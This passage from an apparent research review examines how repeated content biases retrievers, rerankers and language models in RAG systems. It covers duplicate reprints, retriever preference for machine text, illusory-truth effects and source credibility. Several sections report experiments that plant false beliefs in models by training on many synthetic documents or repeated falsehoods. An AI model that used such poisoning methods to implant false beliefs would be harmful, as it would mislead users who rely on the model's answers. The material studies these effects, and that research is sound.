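Biases other than the one towards repetition probably explain most of this failure. The document without the answer was also much shorter and began with the name, while the other surrounded its answer with unrelated text. When Fayyaz and colleagues tested each bias separately, the bias towards repeated names was weaker than those towards short documents, exact matches of a name and information near the beginning. The combined test shows that a document with no answer can outrank one that has it, but not how often this happens in ordinary collections, where few documents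 resemble either of these.

Rerankers do not always correct such errors, even though they read the query and the document together. *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities* (Hagström, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared six rerankers with BM25. On questions about Wikipedia passages, GPT-4o put a correct passage first 85% of the time, against 46% for BM25. On web passages collected for checking claims, the gap was smaller, at 73% against 66%. There, all six rerankers put BM25's top passage first more often than they put a correct one first, and GPT-4o chose BM25's top passage 83% of the time.

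The fact-checking data had few candidate passages for each claim, so some of this agreement with BM25 would have arisen by chance. But the rerankers also tended to fail when a wrong passage shared more words with the query than the right one. The instructions affected the results. With a prompt written for fact-checking, GPT-4o chose a correct passage 83% of the time and agreed with BM25 slightly less often than with the labels.

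### How copies take up the top k

Suppose six reprints of the agency's story each score 0.82, the laboratory's accurate report scores 0.80, and three background documents on lead in water pipes score between 0.70 and 0.75. The system passes the top five documents to the generator. The laboratory's report ranks seventh, so the generator receives it only if the operator has removed at least two of the reprints. If the operator has removed all but one, the generator receives that reprint, the laboratory's report and the three background documents.

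| Reprints left in the collection | Rank of the laboratory's report | Top five |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | Five reprints |
| 5 | 6 | Five reprints |
| 4 | 5 | Four reprints and the report |
| 2 | 3 | Two reprints, the report and two background documents |
| 1 | 2 | One reprint, the report and three background documents |

The scores are the same in every row. Removing one reprint still leaves the report out of the results, but removing two brings it in. Software that deletes only exact duplicates would not bring it in if five of the six reprints had each been lightly edited in a different way. Raising k to seven would also admit the report, but the generator would then see six documents on one side and one on the other.

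Edited copies also have more chances to outrank a competing document, because each edit changes the score slightly. If each version had an independent 30% chance of outscoring the laboratory's report, six versions would give an 88% chance that at least one did. The true advantage is smaller because real edits of the same story would have similar scores.

Web collections contain enough copies for this to matter. Fröbe, Hagen and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near-Duplicate Detection*, cite older studies in which about 30% of web pages were near-duplicates. In an extreme case they give from a large research collection, 40 of the 47 relevant documents for one test query were near-duplicates of the same Wikipedia article. Commercial search engines usually show only one version of such a page. Many RAG systems don't filter out duplicates, and *Byte-Exact Deduplication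 in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains how they arise. Different documents in a company's files may contain the same passage, or the index may hold the same text under two identifiers. Systems that combine a word-matching retriever with a dense one can also receive the same document from both, unless they merge the two lists properly.

Even candidates drawn from one long document often repeat information, because reports restate their charts in the text and their findings in a summary. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that each came with retrieved candidates and a list of those that counted as evidence. In 28.1% of 196 questions, a candidate not on the list was enough by itself to establish a fact needed for the answer. In 52.0%, at least one needed fact had two or more supporting candidates.

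Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) note in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* that the worry about copies crowding out other material assumes that the other material is worth having. If one document contains the whole answer, four copies of it do little harm to the ranking. Questions that need facts from several documents are more vulnerable. In a test on such questions reported in *AdaGATE* (2026), the accuracy of a basic RAG system fell from 58.5% to 47.5% when redundant passages doubled the pool of candidates. The drop is consistent with redundant passages displacing needed ones, although accuracy also depends on how the generator used the passages it received. Operators can counter the problem by removing duplicates or using a reranker that penalizes overlap between the chosen documents.

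Copies in a ranking model's training data can raise scores indirectly. Fröbe and colleagues describe an earlier study that varied the number of near-duplicates of Wikipedia pages in the training data. Models trained on more of them could rank near-duplicates higher. In that case, copying had changed what the model learned about relevance, which would affect even queries on topics where no one had copied any documents.

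### Links, clicks and citations

Web search engines also use signals from outside a page's text. The best known is PageRank, which Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, introduced in 1998. It scores a page higher when many other pages link to it, and links from high-scoring pages count for more. The idea came from academic citations, which scholarly search engines can use in a similar way. Search engines can also learn from clicks, by treating results that people often choose as better matches for the query.

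These signals measure popularity more directly than anything in BM25 or an embedding, and copying a document does not automatically increase them. If 60 websites link to the agency's story and the links are spread evenly over five reprints, each reprint has 12 links, so a laboratory report with 20 links would rank above all of them by simple link count.

Links are better evidence than automatic reprints in one respect, because someone chose to add them. But a link is only weak evidence that this person believes the page. Articles that debunk a rumour often link to it, and researchers cite papers in order to criticize them. Clicks are even weaker evidence of truth, because people choose a result before they have read it. They also tend to click on results near the top, so a page can get clicks because it ranks high, and those clicks can keep it there.

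A RAG system that searches a company's files may have no links or clicks to use, but they may have indirectly influenced its retriever's training. Many dense retrievers train on MS MARCO, which contains real queries to Microsoft's Bing search engine. For each query, paid workers looked at up to ten passages selected by Bing and marked the ones they used to write an answer. Craswell and colleagues point out that Bing's ranking could draw on information such as billions of past queries. They think this probably strengthens the labels by making them less dependent on any one academic method, such as BM25. But a passage that Bing ranked too low could not become a positive example, so past popularity may have influenced what these retrievers learned to treat as relevant.

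### Machine-written text

The leading explanation for the illusory truth effect in people is that repeated statements are easier to process. A retriever could have a similar weakness if it gave higher scores to text that a language model can easily predict. Researchers measure predictability with perplexity, which is low when each word is likely given the words before it. Text written by language models usually has low perplexity, so it is useful for testing whether retrievers have this weakness.

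Dai and colleagues (2024) reported that neural retrievers ranked passages written by language models above human passages with the same meaning. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) reproduced this result for four retrievers, but noticed that all four had been trained on MS MARCO. They then tested versions of other retrievers that had not yet had this training, on collections that paired each human passage with a machine rewrite.

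The figures below compare how well each retriever placed human and machine versions of the right passage in first position. They give the difference between the two scores as a percentage of their average. A positive value means the retriever favoured human text.

| Retriever | Scientific claims, before MS MARCO | Scientific claims, after | Search questions, before | Search questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
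| Contriever | +19.9 | −25.5 | +17.7 | −22.6 |
| E5 | −117.2 | −37.7 | +51.0 | −17.2 |

Contriever switched from favouring human text to favouring machine text on both collections. E5 started with opposite preferences on the two and ended up favouring machine text on both, although its preference on the scientific claims weakened. Ordinary training can therefore produce a preference for machine text, which is not inherent in dense retrieval.

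Huang and colleagues reached the same conclusion with 13 retrievers and 14 collections. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text on every collection, though some of the differences were not statistically significant. The other eight gave mixed results. One of them, SimCSE, favoured human text on 13 of the 14 collections, but favoured machine text on 13 after the researchers trained it on MS MARCO. The label-trained retrievers still favoured machine text when the researchers lengthened the machine passages, which had often been shorter than the human ones.

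They attribute this preference to the training examples. Passages labelled as relevant in MS MARCO have lower perplexity than the rest of the collection and use slightly rarer words. Machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways. A retriever that learns what relevant passages look like would then score machine text higher without any information about who wrote it.

Perplexity alone explains little of the preference for machine text, which is well established in some retrievers. Across about 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents, Huang and colleagues found correlations between perplexity and score of only −0.02 to −0.03. Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the retrievers' own internal representations and found that it agreed with relevance at a rate close to chance. The evidence that retrievers have an equivalent of fluency is therefore weak. The preference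 for machine text is also not direct evidence about repeated claims, since each machine passage had the same meaning as the human passage it competed with. However, rewording a story with a language model may give the new versions a small advantage over the original.

### Whether rerankers respond to repeated claims

A listwise reranker reads several candidates together, so it could rank a document higher because other candidates repeat its claims. It could also rank repetitive documents lower to make room for new information. Few studies seem to have tested this directly.

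The closest study is probably *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (Arat and Sefer, 2026). Arat and Sefer took 345 groups of eight news articles, with each group covering a single topic, and used the first sentence of an editor's summary as the query. They gave three language models all eight articles in shuffled order and told them to rank the articles by relevance only. They then measured the overlap between the highest-ranked articles by dividing the number of words two articles shared by the number of distinct words in the two combined.

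GPT-5-mini chose slightly more repetitive sets of articles than BM25. On a scale from 0 to 1, its top three articles overlapped by 0.011 more and its top five by 0.004 more. Llama 3.1 8B chose a slightly less repetitive top five, which overlapped by 0.009 less than BM25's, and Qwen2.5 7B was in between. Comparing the articles' embeddings gave the same pattern.

These results don't show that GPT-5-mini favours repetition itself. Articles that report the main point of a story tend to resemble each other, so a model that selected articles only for the main point would also choose overlapping ones. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to vary how many articles repeat a claim while keeping the rest of the pool as similar as possible.

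The Eastmere case could serve as such a test. The pool would always contain eight documents, including the agency's story and the laboratory's report. At first the other six would be about unrelated matters, and the experimenter would replace them one at a time with reprints of the story, shuffling the order each time. The experimenter would measure how often the original story ranks above the laboratory's report. A pointwise reranker would check the set-up, because its scores for those two documents cannot change when the other six do.

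## Familiar claims: training data and earlier exposure

A generator or model judge may have already processed a claim before it receives the retrieved documents that contain it, either in its training data or earlier in the same conversation. Training changes the model's weights (also called parameters), the stored numbers that determine how it responds to every prompt. An earlier message doesn't change the weights, and it affects an answer only while it remains in the model's context, the text the model can process at one time.

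### Why common claims become probable

A language model is trained to predict the next word. At each step, the training procedure adds a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the total penalty.

Suppose six training documents contain the words "lead in Eastmere's tap water is". Five continue with "above the limit" and one with "below the limit". If the model gives the first continuation a probability of p and the second 1 − p, the total penalty is:

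−5 × log p − log(1 − p)

With natural logarithms, this is 4.16 at p = 0.5, 2.70 at p = 5/6 and 3.25 at p = 0.95. It is lowest at 5/6, the first continuation's share of the documents. The formula does not depend on whether the five documents are copies or whether the water contains lead. If the developer removes four of the five as duplicates before training, the best value of p falls to 0.5.

Real models only approximate these shares. They don't memorize every sentence, and they can use the surrounding text, so a model might predict "above" in a news story and "below" in a laboratory report. A model can also assign a sentence a high probability without rating it as true. Articles that debunk a rumour repeat its wording, but they also link that wording to words such as "false" and "hoax".

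Matching frequencies usually makes a model more accurate, because wrong answers tend to differ from each other. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) considers a case where half the documents state the right answer and the other half are spread evenly over N wrong ones. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 50%/N, or 5% if there were ten. If the model always gave its most probable answer, it would be right every time. This advantage disappears if all the wrong documents contain the same error.

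### Frequency and factual recall

Kandpal et al. (2023) and Mallen et al. (2023) reported that language models answer questions about well-known subjects more accurately than questions about obscure ones. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) summarizes their work as showing that accuracy depends strongly on a subject's popularity and on the amount of evidence about it in the training text. Researchers usually concluded that models had failed to store the rarer facts.

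That explanation no longer fits the strongest models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it given the original passage up to the answer. They counted it as recalled if the model could also answer questions about it in two wordings and in both directions, such as which band first played at a certain club and where that band first played. They compared facts from the least visited fifth of the pages with those from the most visited fifth.

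| Gemini-3-Pro | Rare facts | Popular facts |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled immediately, if stored | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Recalled after reasoning, if stored | 83.4% | 95.9% |

The model had stored nearly all the facts in both groups, but it was much better at recalling the popular ones. Letting it write out reasoning before answering reduced the gap from about 21 points to 12.5. Page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact occurs in training text, which the developers of these models do not publish.

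*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that a model's recall rises with its size and with the topic's frequency, and that larger models can recall less-cited research papers.

Frequency may also influence how firmly a model keeps to a learned answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gave 31 models prompts that contradicted facts they had learned. Models tended to favour the learned answer over the one in the prompt when they were larger or when the question was about a frequently mentioned entity. But the effect of frequency disappeared in some sizes of the Qwen3 model, and rewording the question could change the share of learned answers by up to 95 percentage points.

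None of this shows that models rate a common claim as truer. An earlier study came closer by asking models to judge whether one statement follows from another. McKenna and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, described two errors:

- **Attestation bias** is relying too much on what the model has memorized about a statement. "Paris has many museums" does not imply "Paris is the capital of France", but a model with this bias may answer that it does because the second statement is familiar.
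- **Relative frequency bias** is using how common the words are to decide whether one statement implies another. This shortcut often works, because general words are usually more common than specific ones. Anyone who sprints also runs, and "run" is the more common word.

Both biases considerably changed the answers of models from three major families. Attestation bias could lead a model judge to decide that a document supports a claim when it does not, because the claim is familiar. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) mathematically describes a similar error, in which the prompt points to one entity but the model follows an association with another that was more frequent in training.

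### Repeated falsehoods in training

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, tested whether repetition in training can replace a true answer with a false one. They paired each well-established fact, such as that hockey players hit a puck, with a plausible false alternative, such as that they hit a ball. They wrote both versions in many styles, including news stories, encyclopedia entries and forum posts. They then continued training four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 of these items and varied how much of the text was false.

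| False share of the added training text | Answers that gave the false alternative |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55% |

The share of unclear answers stayed at around 25–35%, so the models mostly switched from one answer to the other rather than just becoming less certain. They often kept the right answer through a long stretch of training, then changed quickly. People's ratings, by contrast, rise most at the first repetition.

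When the researchers asked a model to justify a false answer, it first gave a coherent but false explanation. After more training, its explanations broke down into loops and fragments. The models also did much worse on a test of common sense, so the training had damaged more than the chosen facts.

The conditions in this experiment were extreme because the added text contained only the 52 items. Raising the false share also lowered the true share, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of repeating a falsehood more often from that of repeating the truth less often.

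In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 24 false claims. For each claim, they used 40,000 machine-written documents that treated it as true and 40,000 ordinary web documents. The models usually applied the claims in related tasks. For example, a model trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F, was asked to write code for a smart oven. The models also continued to treat most of the claims as true when told that their training had included something false. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, held up less well.

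This experiment did not test repetition alone, since the documents also included background and supporting reasons. Slocum and colleagues found that models applied a claim more widely after training on many kinds of document than after training on paraphrases of a single description. A false story might therefore influence a model more if many writers elaborate on it than if one version is reprinted as many times.

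### Separating truth from frequency

True claims are usually more common than false ones, so it is hard to tell whether a model has learned to favour true claims or only frequent ones. Krestnikov separated the two by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then added up the probability that the model gave to the correct solution and all the possible wrong ones, and measured the correct solution's share of that total. A model that had learned only frequencies would score 50%.

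When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, while smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution. When one false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, the same model scored 48.8%, or 49.3% when the solutions were equally long. Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters scored similarly, at 54.5% to 56.8% for random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% for errors from one false rule.

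Krestnikov also raised the number of random errors for each correct solution.

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Correct share expected from frequency alone | Correct share measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

The first row is below 59.0% because this test used a slightly different set of problems. The model preferred correct solutions more often than their frequency alone would predict, but only when the errors had no pattern. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the model preferred whichever kind of solution was more frequent. It preferred the wrong solution in 72% of pairs when wrong solutions made up 60% of the training text, and in 90% when they made up 80%.

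One other false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a problem, did put wrong solutions at a disadvantage, and Krestnikov could not explain why. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones. Five reprints of a false story about Eastmere fit neither condition exactly, because they all give the same wrong answer but don't follow a rule that predicts wrong answers to other questions. The results for a consistent rule apply more directly to a false theory or a coordinated campaign, whose claims support each other.

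Other researchers have looked for a signal of truth inside models by training a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell true statements from false ones using the numbers a model computes while processing them. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that such probes also work on kinds of statements they were not trained on. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether wording alone could explain this. A classifier given only the words and trained on statements comparing two numbers scored 0.49, close to chance, on statements about Spanish translations, while the probes scored 0.97.

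This rules out wording as the explanation, but not frequency, because correct translations probably also occur more often than wrong ones. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that its truth probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested probes on statements that looked less and less like training text, and concluded that the signal depends on superficial resemblance to that text.

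*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) tried to avoid the problem by training models on an artificial world in which each subject has exactly one true attribute. Each training text made two statements, and if one was false, the other tended to be false too. Working out whether a text was reliable therefore helped the models predict what came next, and they developed a signal of truth. But only a small fraction of the texts were false, so the true attribute was still the most common one for each subject.

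The internal signal also changes with the training text. Slocum and colleagues found that after training, their models represented many of the false claims much like true ones. A probe can therefore show what a model has learned to treat as true, but not whether the training text was right. To separate truth from frequency, researchers would need to compare widespread misconceptions with obscure truths.

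### Earlier exposure in the same conversation

A person who sees a statement for the second time has only a memory of the first, while a language model can still process the earlier text word for word if it is in the context. A change in the model's rating might therefore come from something like familiarity, or from the model matching what it wrote earlier.

Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, ran the same experiment on 1,000 people and on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model since withdrawn. They wrote 100 statements, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches". Each participant, human or simulated, rated 32 statements and then a second set of 32, half of them repeated from the first. Participants rated each statement from 1 to 6 for truth, interest, importance or sentiment (how cheerful it was). Because the model had no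 memory between prompts, the second prompt listed the ratings it had given to the first set.

They described the effect of repetition with a line:

Rating after exposure = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

Here r is the statement's rating when new, and 3.5 is the middle of the scale. For truth ratings, people had an offset of 0.26 and a tilt of −0.15, and the model had an offset of 0.54 and a tilt of −0.18. The model's rating would therefore rise by 0.54 for a statement it rated 3.5 when new, but by only 0.27 for one it rated 5.

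Earlier exposure had no significant effect on ratings of interest, importance or sentiment, in people or in the model. This suggests that the effect is specific to truth rather than a mere-exposure effect. The effect on truth disappeared when participants had rated the statement's truth in the first round. People show the same pattern in other experiments, but the model may have copied its earlier truth rating, which the second prompt contained.

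### Four models in a simulated news feed

*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested four newer models with the same 100 statements. Each model was told to act as a social media user and shown five news feeds in a row, with four posts in each. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 posts were different statements that appeared once each. The model could share each post, comment on it or do nothing.

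In the same conversation, the model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones on one of the four qualities, from 1 to 7. The researchers built ten versions of the feeds for each statement and ran each version three times. They tested three of the models at two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and GPT-5-nano at one. This produced 336,000 ratings, of which they discarded 155.

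The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated repeated statements than new ones.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

All the differences were statistically significant except GPT-5-nano's for truth and importance. Truth ratings rose by almost the same amount for Gemma and Qwen, but Bouleimen and colleagues interpret the two results differently. They count Gemma's result as an illusory truth effect because its truth ratings rose more than its ratings of any other quality. Qwen's ratings rose on all four qualities, and more for importance than for truth, so they attribute its result to mere exposure, a general preference for familiar statements.

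This classification is reasonable but not certain. Gemma's ratings of importance and sentiment also rose by more than half a point, so part of the rise in its truth rating may come from a general preference too. A post that keeps appearing in a feed may also be more important, since people seem to be talking about it. Both models rated repeated statements as truer by about one point.

The effect in these two models is about as large as in people. In Hassan and Barber's first experiment, showing people a statement five times raised their truth ratings by 0.73 on a scale from 1 to 6, or 15% of the scale's range. Gemma's ratings rose by 16% of the range of its scale. However, the people gave their ratings a week later, while the models still had all five feeds in their context.

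Ratings rose more for less plausible statements. On the fitted line for Gemma at the higher temperature, a statement rated 2 when new would rise by 1.6 points, and one rated 6 would rise by 0.14. Statements near the top of the scale have less room to rise, but the result was similar when the researchers left out those rated above 6. The statement that started at 2 would still be at 3.6, on the "false" side of the midpoint.

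Repetition, the quality rated and the choice of model together explained only 6.4% of the variation in ratings. Differences between statements explained 24.3%, and differences between versions of the feeds explained 25.3%. Repetition alone is therefore a poor guide to how a model will rate a particular statement in a particular feed. The average shifts were not necessarily small, since even a one-point rise can explain little of the variation when ratings differ widely for other reasons.

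The study also had fewer independent observations than ratings, because the models gave practically identical answers when the researchers repeated a run, and changing the temperature made no difference.

The experiment compared five showings with none, so it did not test whether the four later showings added to the effect of the first. The models' own reactions could also have influenced the ratings. In Bouleimen and colleagues' published example conversation, the model shares the repeated statement in the last two feeds before rating it. It might have rated the statement as truer because that was consistent with having shared it.

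A higher rating also may not mean that the model changed its internal assessment. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words became much more common when they put a false fact in the prompt of an ordinary Qwen3-8B model. After they trained a model on 10,000 documents asserting the fact, the words were no longer unusually common. Training on the falsehood seems to have changed the model more deeply than stating it in a prompt. However, *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a study in which a conversation partner's assertion shifted a model's internal signal of truth, and reports its own evidence of the same effect.

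### What small models reveal about larger ones

Bouleimen and colleagues chose small models because simulations with many agents need fast models. Three of the four have 4 to 8 billion parameters, and none is among the leading models of late 2026. Their results show that some language models rate repeated statements as truer, but do not provide an estimate of this effect for a current frontier model.

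The results also show no clear trend with model size. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are about the same size, but the effect on judgments of truth was ten times larger in Qwen. Griffin and colleagues found the effect in a much larger model, a version of GPT-3 that they describe as having about 200 billion parameters. Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that training decisions matter more than size. They also say that safety measures in larger commercial models might suppress human-like biases, and that models trained to reason before answering could behave differently.

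Bouleimen and colleagues summarize other experiments that tested larger models on related questions. Fastowski and Kasneci (2024) repeatedly gave models false information to see whether the models would abandon correct answers. Llama-2-13b soon became less accurate, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were resilient. This result does not rule out an illusory truth effect in the two GPT models, because a falsehood that contradicts a known answer is easier to resist than one about an obscure subject, such as a little-known aqueduct.

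Geng and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion. In Bouleimen and colleagues' study, repetition had no effect on what GPT-5-nano, a smaller model in the same family, judged to be true. The two results are compatible because a discussion can introduce new arguments, while the posts in that study only repeated the same sentence. A model that changed its answer in response to a good argument would not be mistaking repetition for truth.

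## Repetition against source credibility when documents disagree

A generator that reads five website reprints of a claim and a university laboratory report contradicting it can count the documents on each side. If the documents name their publishers, it can also give the laboratory more weight than the websites. Researchers have tested whether repetition or source matters more to language models by giving them conflicting documents and varying the named sources and the number of times each claim appears.

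### Conflicts between documents and with parametric knowledge

Two retrieved documents conflict when they give incompatible answers to the same question, as a reprint and the laboratory's report do. A document conflicts with a model's parametric knowledge when it contradicts the answer the model would give from training alone. If a model had learned that Eastmere's water was safe, a single reprint would conflict with that knowledge, even if the prompt did not include the laboratory's report.

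Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, distinguish disagreements between documents that come from outdated information, misinformation and differing opinions. They point out that some cases call for a firm correction and others for a balanced summary. Counting documents does not help tell these cases apart. For example, a town's old population figure may appear in far more documents than the new one.

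Models usually accept a document's answer over the one they learned. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, gave Llama 2 7B three passages that contradicted an answer it had learned correctly. On average, its responses then contained 82% of the words in the false answer and 19% of the words in its earlier answer. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) reports that five more recent models also usually adopted the document's answer, except on a test set with obviously false claims. The models pointed out the conflict least often on the test set that misled them most often.

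Jin and colleagues also tested conflicts between documents. They gave Llama 2 7B 5, 10 or 20 passages and varied the ratio of true to misleading ones. The model tended to give the answer that most of the passages supported. This test covered only one model and did not separate the number of passages from the number of sources. In a related test, models more often chose passages that agreed with their parametric knowledge, so a model might follow the majority partly because it already favoured that answer.

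Xie and colleagues (2024) also reported that models side with the majority, and found that models shown evidence both for and against an answer they had learned tended to keep it. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) found that models give more weight to a document's relevance to the question than to signs of its credibility. Their study examined what kind of evidence convinces models, but not whether it matters who published it.

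### Which sources models favour

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested the effect of the source directly. They used invented people, buildings, organizations and other entities that no model could have learned about in training. They tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

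The researchers took a table of facts about each entity and altered one value at a time, such as a person's date of birth, to produce 7,440 pairs of original and altered tables. A model read both tables in a pair and answered a question about the altered value by choosing A or B. When no sources were named, the models chose the altered value between 49% and 54% of the time, so the two versions were about equally plausible to them.

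The researchers then named a source above each table and measured how the answer changed:

Source preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A with no sources named)

P(A) is the probability the model gives table A's answer, as a share of the total for A and B. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.55 when no source is named, and 0.70 when table A comes from a civil registry and table B from a social media user. The source preference is then 0.15, or 15 percentage points in favour of the registry. Subtracting the first probability removes any preference the model already had for one of the answers. The researchers presented each conflict pair in both orders and averaged this measure over all the pairs.

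The sources were invented too. They included government agencies such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", local newspapers, social media users and people with common names. Eleven of the 13 models favoured governments and newspapers over both kinds of individual. The ranking that best represented all the models put governments first, then newspapers, then people and social media users. Every model favoured a table with a named source over one marked as having no source available.

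The models also showed popularity bias, favouring newspapers with a larger stated circulation and social media users with more followers. When Schuster and colleagues relabelled the circulation figure as an article number, the preference disappeared, so the models were not just responding to a large number. Other details, including a person's age, gender or academic title, had little effect.

A model's stated opinion of a source did not always match its behaviour. The researchers also asked each model directly which of two sources was more credible, with no tables in the prompt. In 139 of 195 combinations of model and type of comparison, the stated preference was in the same direction as the one shown in the model's behaviour, but stronger. In another 38, it was in the opposite direction.

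### Repeated tables and additional sources

Schuster and colleagues tested repetition by setting one table from a government agency, the most favoured type of source, against tables from social media users, the least favoured. They compared three ways of strengthening the social media side: two users each supplied a copy of the same table, two users were named above a single table, or one user's table appeared twice.

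The figures below show how much each change shifted the source preference, compared with the case where one user's table conflicted with the government's. They are in percentage points, averaged over the 13 models.

| | One table | Two identical tables |
|---|---|---|
| **One user named** | 0 (starting point) | 30.0 |
| **Two users named** | 6.2 | 33.9 |

Adding a second copy of the table had a large effect, 30.0 points with one user named and 27.7 with two. Naming a second user added only 6.2 points with one table and 3.9 with two. These differences are approximate because the researchers averaged the size of each model's shift, ignoring its direction. All the models favoured the social media answer when there were two tables, even from the same user, but kept to the government's answer when two users were named above one table.

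These responses are nearly the reverse of what the evidence justifies. Suppose the government agency is right 80% of the time and each social media user 60% of the time, and one of the two answers must be right. When one user contradicts the agency, the agency's answer has a 73% chance of being right. A second, independent user who agreed with the first would lower this to 64%, a shift of 9 points. Repeating the first user's table should leave it at 73%. The prompt named the same user above both tables, so it contained the information needed to discount the repeat.

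A small preference for credible sources is easy to reverse. Before any repetition, Gemma 3 4B favoured the government over social media by only 3.4 points. Repeating the social media table shifted this by 33.2 points, so the model then favoured the repeated answer by about 30 points. The preference for named sources over unnamed ones was stronger, but the models still mostly favoured a table with no source when it appeared twice and the table with a named source appeared once. An instruction to weigh credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't remove it.

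The pattern suggests that the models responded much more to repeated text than to the number of named sources. But they could also have counted each table as separate evidence, regardless of the name above it. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the repeated text always appeared in its own table. Repeating the disputed value inside a single table could separate them. The condition with two names above one table is also ambiguous, since a model might read it as one joint document rather than two people's separate reports.

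Document order could explain part of the effect. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, found that models give more weight to earlier passages. When Llama 3.1 8B summarized passages about different things with the same name, the first passage accounted for 69% of the measured influence on its summary. Schuster and colleagues also found strong position biases in many of their models, so they tried every order of the tables.

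Trying every order balances the positions only when each side has the same number of tables. A model that always chose the first table's answer would choose the repeated answer in two-thirds of the orders, compared with half when each side has one table. Its preference would shift by 17 points even if repetition had no effect on it. Even in this extreme case, position would explain only a little over half of the 30-point shift.

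Some models respond more to the number of sources than to repetition. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* reports that Llama 3.2, when judging claims, accepted none of those with three copies from one outlet but 71% of those with copies from three outlets.

### Several right answers with uneven support

For ordinary questions, RAG systems often retrieve documents of different lengths and styles, unlike Schuster and colleagues' matching tables. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) built a test closer to this situation, called RAMDocs, with 500 questions about ambiguous names. For example, a question about when Michael Jordan was born has one right answer for the basketball player and another for a professor of the same name.

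Each question has one to three right answers, and each right answer has one to three supporting documents from the web. Up to two more documents contain a false answer, and up to two others are irrelevant or low quality. A model receives 5.5 documents on average, of which 3.8 support a right answer. Its response counts as correct only if it includes every right answer and no false one. With all the documents in one prompt, Llama 3.3 70B was correct 32.6% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 25.0% and Qwen2.5 72B 20.6%.

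Wang and colleagues then used 200 questions to test how uneven support affects Llama 3.3 70B. Each question had two right answers and no false or irrelevant documents. One answer always had one supporting document, while the other had one to three. Accuracy fell by up to 8% as the support became more uneven, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model leaving out the answer with fewer documents.

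Omitting an answer for this reason would be a mistake, because extra documents about the basketball player are no evidence against the professor's date of birth, even if they come from independent sources. But the prompt also became longer as the researchers added documents, which could have caused some of the decline.

In another test, two right answers had one document each, and the researchers added up to three documents that supported the same false answer. Accuracy fell by 46%. This shows that a few agreeing documents can do a lot of damage when they are wrong, but it is less clear how much of the drop came from mistaking repetition for truth. The false answer had more documents behind it than either right answer, and a model without relevant parametric knowledge may have had little reason to reject it.

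### When one answer is more plausible

Schuster and colleagues chose answers that were about equally plausible. This makes the effect of a source or a repetition easier to measure, but it probably also makes the model's answer easier to change. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) reports that models change some answers as soon as a prompt asserts a different one, change others only after several repetitions, and keep some however often the prompt repeats the assertion.

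A formula from Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, helps to explain why. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, which are 0 when two answers are equally likely:

Final log-odds = w × initial log-odds + push

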